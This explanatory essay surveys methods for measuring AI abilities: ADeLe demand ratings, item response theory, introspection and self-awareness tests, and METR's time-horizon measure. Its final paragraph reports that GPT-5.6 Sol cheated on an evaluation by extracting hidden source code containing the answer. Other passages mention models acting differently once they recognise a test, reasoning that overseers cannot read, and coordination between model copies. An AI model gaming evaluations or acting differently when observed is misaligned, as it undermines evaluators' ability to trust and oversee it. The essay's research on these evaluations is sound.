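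A few weeks after the preprint, the evaluation organisation METR published a measure of AI progress based on how long tasks take people. In 2026, the ADeLe Team, which developed the rating method, described METR's measure as close to its own volume scale, except that METR measured the times instead of rating them. The team argues that no single dimension can explain or predict much.

### A language model as the rater

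The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Some are from exams for people, including the SAT and the LSAT, but ADeLe uses only the questions, not the exams' scoring. Zhou and colleagues removed questions with doubtful answers or unclear wording, which left 16,108. GPT-4o read each question with each rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a level, producing 289,944 ratings.

Five of the authors checked a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what random ratings would produce, and 0.7 is the usual threshold for "good". They then discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. GPT-4o gave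 one question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science, while the people had agreed on 0, presumably because the question is about biology.

This shows that GPT-4o can apply the rubrics about as consistently as people who know the project well. It doesn't show that the levels are correct. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that human ratings are not a gold standard. They put more weight on whether the ratings predict which questions a system will get right.

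### Reading an ability from a curve

Zhou and colleagues gave all the questions to 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the demand level. Few questions require only one ability, so at each level they kept only the questions with no higher rating on any other scale. For example, a question at level 4 in natural sciences counted towards that scale only if its other ratings were 4 or below.

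For Llama-3.1-405B and natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. An S-shaped curve fitted to the results falls to a 50% chance of success at a demand level of 4.3, so the model's ability is 4.3. It should fail half the questions at that level, fewer at level 3 and more at level 5.

The model's average on these questions was 62%. If a tester added 500 more copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability. This stability is the main advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which depends on how many hard questions the test contains.

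However, the ability scores depend partly on the choice of questions. If a new set of level 4 natural science questions also required level 4 logic, a model with weak logic would get a lower science score. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how the demands are correlated in the question set. They also assume that every system's success rate reaches zero at level 20, where no questions exist, and give this point half of the total weight when they fit the curve. The scores above 5 that some of the stronger models received therefore depend partly on this assumption.

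In the profiles of the 15 models, knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering score higher in logical and quantitative reasoning. They also score higher in modelling other minds, although that result is based on only about 300 questions. In both the Llama and the DeepSeek families, the largest model scores little better than the second-largest on almost every scale.

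### From profiles to predictions

Suppose a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and faces a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Three of its abilities exceed the demands, but the second is two levels short, so the comparison predicts that the system will fail for lack of that ability. A system with more of the second ability might succeed, and so might this one if the question required less of it.

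Turning this comparison into a probability is harder. The S-shaped function from the measurement layouts converts the four differences into chances of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Multiplying them gives 0.07, a confident prediction of failure. One of the formulas in the supplement takes their geometric mean instead, which gives 0.52 because the three strengths largely offset the one weakness. With 18 scales, a single weakness would lower the mean even less.

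For their main results, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest learned to use the 18 ratings and the unguessability score to predict whether its model would answer a question correctly. They compared these forests with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for this purpose, and the other is a random forest that uses the average of numerical codes for the question's words.

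The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
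| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings are no better than the trained Llama's on familiar tasks, but they worsen less when the questions are new. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differ from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama. Training with the ratings took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The supplement to the *Nature* version reports nearly the same results for the demand ratings.

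Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

In a tougher comparison in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. This rating alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, where it did slightly better than the trained Llama. The 18 scales raise the AUROC by about 0.11 on familiar tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Their main benefit on new benchmarks may therefore be the explanation rather than the extra accuracy, since a general difficulty rating doesn't show what a question requires.

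The advantage of the demand ratings on new benchmarks is also smallest for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, where it would be most useful. The ratings scored 0.71 for o1 and the trained Llama 0.70, compared with 0.83 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves little evidence of where a strong model fails. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the problem would be worse for them.

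### What existing benchmarks require

Demand ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too narrow a range of levels in the intended ability. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time, such as TimeQA, have this fault. A benchmark lacks specificity if its questions also require other abilities. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning requires a good deal of almost every ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression.

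The ADeLe Team scored 14 benchmarks for validity. The scores match the number of abilities that a benchmark both should and does measure, divided by the number that it should measure, does measure, or both. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the LSAT and SAT questions. A benchmark may score 0% just because its questions cover a narrow range of demand levels, so the score doesn't mean that LSAT questions require no reasoning.

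In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One of the small DeepSeek models gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It gets 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. GSM8K is near the bottom of the reasoning scales, the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and the hard ones are mostly at level 4. All three results are consistent if the model's ability lies between levels 3 and 4.

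Other benchmarks get harder for different reasons. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, has its highest ratings for knowledge. Its ratings for reasoning are mostly around 3, though it is often used as evidence of reasoning. GPQA Diamond, its harder subset, requires slightly less reasoning than the full set.

Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely read 2025 paper in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough discs. They argue that more discs mainly add volume. This is less convincing than the OlymMATH case, because each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the moves before it, whereas ten additions are independent of one another. Keeping a long plan consistent could reasonably count as harder reasoning.

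### Item response theory

Item response theory, the usual method for calibrating exams, also puts questions and test-takers on a common scale. A standard version is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, as on ADeLe's curves. Some versions of the formula set a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses. Zhou and colleagues took the idea for unguessability from this minimum.

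Item response theory instead estimates every difficulty b together with all the abilities, from a table of who answered what correctly. It can't estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has attempted, unless an extension of the theory calculates it from the question's features. The zero point and unit of the scale also depend on who took the test and what was in it. If the formula fits everyone equally well, testing a different group only shifts or stretches the scale. It is reasonable to hope for such a fit among adults, but less so among language models, whose population changes quickly.

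In 2025, the research group Epoch AI used item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single capability index. The ADeLe Team objects that adding new models or benchmarks shifts the index's scale, and that one number hides the differences between abilities. It objects similarly to factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that all the models in a sample share or lack, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. The factor analysis that Wang and colleagues cite found three abilities in language models, but another found only one, and a related analysis by Epoch AI found two.

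ADeLe avoids this by fixing the scales in advance and estimating each model's abilities from that model's answers alone. However, it sets a question's level by a rater's judgement instead of evidence from models' answers. If GPT-4o rates a question's demands too high, the rating stays too high however many models answer it easily, whereas item response theory would lower the question's difficulty. Item response theory is probably the safer choice for comparing a fixed group of models on a fixed set of questions, but ADeLe has the advantage when the questions are new or there are no other models to compare with.

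Another team's experiment supports this. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) estimated a model's score on a large benchmark from a small sample of its questions. An earlier method chose the sample using item response theory, which required the results of 319 other models. Bean and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rate the questions on 16 of the ADeLe scales and picked a sample with varied demands. With 0.25% of the questions in a collection of six benchmarks, their estimates were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and the preparation cost less than an eighteenth as much as the earlier method's.

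### Human levels and a machine's judgement

Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities in ADeLe as "non-populational" because a model's score doesn't depend on any other model. But the list of abilities comes partly from human psychology, and the levels refer to how many people in an imagined population, rather than a measured one, could answer a question.

The scales could still work for machines if models succeed less often as demand rises, and on most scales they do. When Zhou and colleagues took only the questions in which a given demand was the highest or tied for highest, success correlated negatively with the demand's level on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the benchmarks contain few suitable questions. These results don't establish measurement invariance, which would require a level to mean the same thing for a person and a model, but they suggest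 that the ratings capture something that makes questions hard for both.

The ADeLe Team responds to the charge of human bias by arguing that every list of abilities reflects a culture, and that people need to be able to understand the results. The team adds that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers check which ones predict performance. The supplement gives some reason to doubt this. Two other taxonomies, one of them Bloom's levels of educational goals, reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. But six of ADeLe's 19 dimensions predict results on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19, so the exact list may not matter much once it is varied enough.

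GPT-4o rated the tasks, but it was also one of the 15 models tested and helped grade the answers. It was the most predictable of the 15, possibly because it gave higher demand ratings to questions it struggles to answer. To check this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. The predictions were about as good as before, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B produced somewhat worse predictions. The results don't depend on one rater, although all three raters are language models and might make the same mistakes.

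Very hard questions are a more lasting problem, because a rater that can't solve a question may misjudge what it requires. Some of the human raters' disagreements arose because a question was beyond their expertise. Zhou and colleagues expect ratings to improve as models do. For stronger systems, they propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the top category into levels from 5 to 10 and above, leaving the existing ratings unchanged.

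### Abilities that are not on the list

A profile can show only the abilities that have a rubric. The first version of ADeLe covers text but not vision, navigation or robot control. Hardly any of its questions require a system to act over many steps, so it provides little evidence about how well agents perform.

The authors present the list as a starting point. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites other researchers to contribute levels, dimensions and benchmarks. In its 2026 reply, the ADeLe Team says the method could cover systems that process images or control a body, and acknowledges that models and agents have advanced greatly since the preprint. The team asks others to help define newer versions but does not present one itself. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand ratings to study propensities, meaning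 what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

Failures that the profile doesn't predict could help identify abilities that the rubrics miss. If a system often fails questions whose demands are all well below its abilities, those questions may require something that no rubric describes. An unlisted strength could likewise show up as unexpected success. This works only if the missing ability affects the answers to existing questions, and benchmark authors have had little reason to write questions for abilities that people don't have.

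## Tests for abilities that people do not have

Some researchers have written such tests anyway, starting from what is peculiar to language models. A model has been trained to predict far more text than any person could read. It can run as many identical copies, and researchers can alter its internal state while it works and then ask it about the change. Human performance is an odd baseline for these tests or no baseline at all, so researchers mostly have to rely on ruling out simpler explanations for a good score.

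### Predicting the next token

In its basic training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, turned this task into a game. Sixty players guessed successive tokens in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, over a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

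Counting correct guesses ignores how confident a predictor is. The usual measure for models is perplexity, which depends on the probability that the predictor gave to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a second game with 54 people estimated them indirectly. It showed two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. In theory, such ratios are enough to calculate the probability that a person gives to the right token y in a context c:

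h(y | c) = 1 / Σ_x r(x, y | c)

Here r(x, y | c) is the player's estimate of how many times as likely x is as y, and the sum runs over all tokens, including y. Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player found one alternative twice as likely as the right token and the other only half as likely. The right token would get a probability of 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or 29%. To avoid 50,000 comparisons per token, the researchers sampled likely alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling. People did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure.

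The second result is less certain than the first. Players could choose only among 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%, some found the scoring hard to understand, and badly calibrated answers raise perplexity a lot. The game may have measured how good people are with probabilities as much as how well they predict text.

The first result also has simpler explanations. Tokens are awkward units for people, and the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words. But this filter also removes many rare names, which favour a predictor with wide knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that such knowledge may account for some of the models' lead, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

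GPT-2 does predict text better than people do, but this is weak evidence about understanding. People can predict worse than GPT-2 and still write more coherent text, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. This adds to the doubts about compression as a test of intelligence, because such a test would rank GPT-2 above people who write better than it does.

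### Knowing that one is a model

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether a model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, count seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions in it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, adapted several of these tasks for a larger benchmark of 14,381 items. Much of AwarenessBench covers abilities that people have, such as reading social cues, but four of its 15 tests concern the model itself:

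| Test | What goes in | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal self | A question such as whether the model needs three meals a day | Answering as a program, not as a person |
| Self-recognition | Continuations of a text by the model and by a person | Telling which is its own |
| Stage judgement | A text typical of training, testing or real use | Naming the right stage |
| Self-image | A question of taste, such as a favourite ice cream flavour, asked ten times | Giving the same answer each time |

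The 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are a poor guide to current models. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. The models averaged about 81% on the minimal-self questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That average may only show that the models learned what their developers taught them to say. Li and colleagues suspect that it reflects safety training, along with built-in instructions to deny having human experiences. Stage judgement is harder to pass by reciting a learned fact, but the style of a text may give the answer away, since multiple-choice questions look like a test. (This ability also matters outside the benchmark, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.)

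A program that always prints "vanilla" would get full marks for self-image without having any image of itself. The score is the sum of the squares of each different answer's share of the total, so ten identical answers score 1, and five answers each of "vanilla" and "chocolate" score 0.5.

Li and colleagues also tested 36 people on a shortened version. They left out minimal self and self-image, which don't transfer to humans. They also skipped self-recognition after three people scored 100% in a trial run, and gave all the human groups 100% for it. The weakest human group was 50.6% ahead of the median model in self-awareness, but half of the human score in that category comes from the assumed 100%, and the other half from a test of whether people know which questions they can answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how models and people differ in knowing what they are.

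### Predicting one's own answers

A model could know things about itself that nobody taught it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data. Their test works as follows:

1. The researchers train one model on questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, for example what the second character of its answer would be.
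2. They train another model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour, with the correct answers.
3. They ask both models about the first model's responses to new kinds of prompt, and check the predictions by running the first model on those prompts.

If training examples were the only source of knowledge, neither model should have a consistent advantage in predicting itself. But both did:

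| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The advantage runs in both directions, so it can't come from one model being better at prediction in general. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

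*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection that these controls don't fully address. Two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second character. Another model can't run the same simulation, so the self-predicting model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that other models lack. Whether using this information counts as introspection depends on the definition.

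*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, measured with a benchmark designed to separate it from outside inference, but performance doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. Binder and colleagues found a similar limit in a case where self-knowledge would have been useful. When asked whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

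### Detecting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection by altering a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

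A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

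Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the most favourable point of injection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. But at any point, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent answers and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is. A model may give the correct name only because the vector pushes it towards that word.

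They also found a tendency to say yes that Lindsey's control questions would not detect. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so the tendency explains only part of the result at this setting. But at many other injection points, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

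*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a "gaslight" condition, in which a prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations. A model that detects changes to its activations should distinguish this from an injection, while one that detects only that something is odd may not. When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. With a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

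This is good evidence that a model can succeed in the original design without being aware of its own activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't test whether Claude would fail the harder version, because they had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. In contrast, Lindsey reports that when a vector was injected while Claude models read an unrelated sentence, they could often name the injected concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they weren't simply mistaking the injection for text.

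Another way to avoid a bias towards yes is to ask where the change happened. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it had to answer. The table shows results for OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

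| Stage | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even when the network was untrained and its settings were random. The alteration is evidently easy to detect, so a model that learns to report it may have learned something quite narrow. A failure can be equally misleading. The released model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers added a vector six layers later that was equally strong relative to the activations there.

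Training can also raise the score directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little extra training enabled models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and name 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on, with no false alarms. The paper uses this result to support its claim that ordinary tests underestimate the ability. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may create a mechanism for this one task. A score after training is therefore better evidence of what a model can learn than of what it could already do.

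### Answering without written steps

An evaluator can measure how much a model can reason without writing anything down by giving it problems of rising difficulty, requiring an immediate answer, and finding the level at which it still gets half of them right. This ability matters because nobody can read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A model that has to answer at once can't store intermediate results in text, so it can use only the fixed number of calculations that its layers perform before the first token of the answer. People also do sums in their heads, but an examiner can't limit them to an exact amount of thinking.

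The self-prediction experiment is a crude version of such a test, because Binder and colleagues allowed no written reasoning. To give the second character of its answer, a model must work out the answer and then extract the character. After training, GPT-4o and Llama could often do this. But GPT-4o predicted the third word of its own output no better than if it had always given the most common answer. The models also failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. A model produces such texts one token at a time, and Binder and colleagues think it probably can't simulate that many steps before answering.

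The pattern fits a limit on unwritten reasoning, but the experiment didn't measure where the limit lies, since nobody had graded the questions by difficulty. The models are also from 2024. A proper test would need new problems, so that a model can't remember the answers, and a correction for lucky guesses. For example, if 80% of a model's completions of number series are even, it can predict whether they are odd or even with 80% accuracy by always saying "even". The evaluator would also need to switch off any reasoning that the software hides from users, as Lederman and Mahowald did with Qwen.

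In another experiment, Lindsey tested for unwritten thought directly by telling models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations resembled the pattern for that word, but less strongly when they were told not to think about it. This shows that a model can represent a concept it isn't writing about, but not that it can reason with that concept.

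### Many copies working together

Copies of a model share everything it has learned, so they might be able to coordinate without communicating. A test could ask two copies, separately, to give the same answer. It must measure how much more often their answers match when matching is the goal, because copies can also match without trying to. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is "Name a word", so two copies would both say "apple" about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97) without any attempt to coordinate. Binder and colleagues tested whether models trained to predict their own behavior were better at coordinating with copies of themselves, and found no clear improvement over comparable models without that training.

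Even if the copies can communicate, the team may succeed just because it makes more attempts. Suppose one copy solves a problem 20% of the time. If ten copies work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten, a team of ten has to beat 89% before its success is evidence of cooperation. A fair comparison would also give a single copy as much computing time as the whole team, whether or not the team counts as a single subject.

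METR reported in August 2026 that it had found large-scale coordination among AI agents, which tests of single agents would not register.

### Validating a test without people

Researchers who test machines in this way have an advantage over psychologists, because they often know the right answer to a question about the subject's inner state. Lindsey knew which concept was in the activations, and Binder and colleagues could run a prompt to see what a model would do. But an accurate report doesn't show how the model produced it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable, and the alteration would cause the message, but the rule doesn't monitor itself in any interesting sense.

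The best substitute for a human reference is often a simpler system that lacks the ability in question. If that system does equally well, the test doesn't require the ability. Singh and colleagues applied this idea to an earlier experiment in which models learned, from examples, to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text matched or beat the models' predictions. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy dropped almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the most common label. The original result therefore didn't show that the models could access their activations.

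Researchers can also create a subject whose inner workings they know, as Burden and colleagues did with their artificial agents. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and others that trained models to give randomly generated weights to the features of a choice. The models could then accurately report those weights, which nobody could have guessed from the question. But the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

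Finally, a score should predict something beyond the test, but the evidence that these scores do is weak so far. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, and the models then improved on one similar task in the Situational Awareness Dataset but not consistently on the others. In AwarenessBench, correlations between the 15 tests range from −0.70 to 0.91, and some tests, including self-image, correlate negatively with most of the others. An average of such scores is unlikely to measure a single trait, even if each test is sound.

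### The trouble with human words

Critics object that words such as "introspection" and "awareness" bring back the assumptions that machine-specific tests are supposed to avoid. AwarenessBench does this in one of its tests of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which is an 18-item questionnaire written for people, with statements such as "I can deal with the problems, recognizing and accepting my limitations". Li and colleagues regard high self-ratings as evidence of ability, but a model that habitually agrees with statements would also rate itself highly. Questionnaire scores correlated negatively with scores on most of the other tests.

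Lindsey is more careful and sets out four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the state must not influence the report through the model's written output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, instead of merely putting the state into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last criterion, and warns that the ability may not have the philosophical significance it has in people.

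Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey and others define their terms functionally, but argue that readers will take "introspective awareness" to mean more than the experiments show. Under some philosophical theories, introspection requires a state about another state, as in "my answer was a guess". Under others, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people, a much easier standard for a machine to meet. A model that predicts its own answers by simulating them would satisfy Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection but not the stricter requirement of the first group of theories.

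It would be safer to describe the result as "detects an added vector" or "predicts its own output" and leave a broader term for later. The comparison with people is still worth keeping, though. Singh and colleagues took their conditions from research on human metacognition, where psychologists had already learned to distrust self-reports. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald see a similar pattern when a model correctly detects a disturbance and then says it was thinking of an apple.

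## Tasks that people cannot finish or cannot check

Human performance is a natural reference for familiar abilities such as programming and mathematics, but even there it isn't always available. Some tasks take so long that hardly anyone will complete them for a study, and others have never been solved. METR, which since 2025 has measured AI progress by how long tasks take people, ran into this limit within about a year. When people can't supply an answer, evaluators can check a solution mechanically, compare it with a record, wait for events to settle the question, or look for contradictions.

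### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time people need. The horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, much as ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent's actions with people's. It doesn't measure how long the system can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete.

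METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The AI agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. As Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the curve has the form:

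ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the length of the task. The log-odds on the left side are zero when p is 50%. The constant α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how far the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the 30-minute tasks and 20% of the 8-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are 1.39 and −1.39. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the log-odds fall by about 0.69 per doubling and reach zero after two doublings. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore 2 hours.

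| Task length | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Real results don't fall exactly on a line, so the software finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be 30 minutes.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average, and the model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

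The shape of the curve matters most for long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then solve 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the 8-hour tasks instead of 20%.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

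### Running out of human times

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Fixing the curve's position requires failures as well as successes, and the best models now fail few of the tasks. METR (2026) made the same point in January, when it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The resulting uncertainty is large. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

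Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid times for 29% of all tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. An expert may estimate the time for a one-hour task quite well from experience, but has less experience to draw on for a task that nobody has completed under test conditions.

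The measured times are biased too, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If people who would have needed ten hours give up after six, the task looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in a pseudonymous forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if the errors affect short and long tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. This result might not hold if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

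Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for such systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take people a month.

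*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from the performance of AI models, calibrates the estimates against tasks with known human times, and uses the result to predict how long people would need for new tasks. This saves a great deal of money on tasks similar to those already timed. If no one can complete a task, however, there is no measured human time to check the prediction against.

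Cheating also complicates measurement. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

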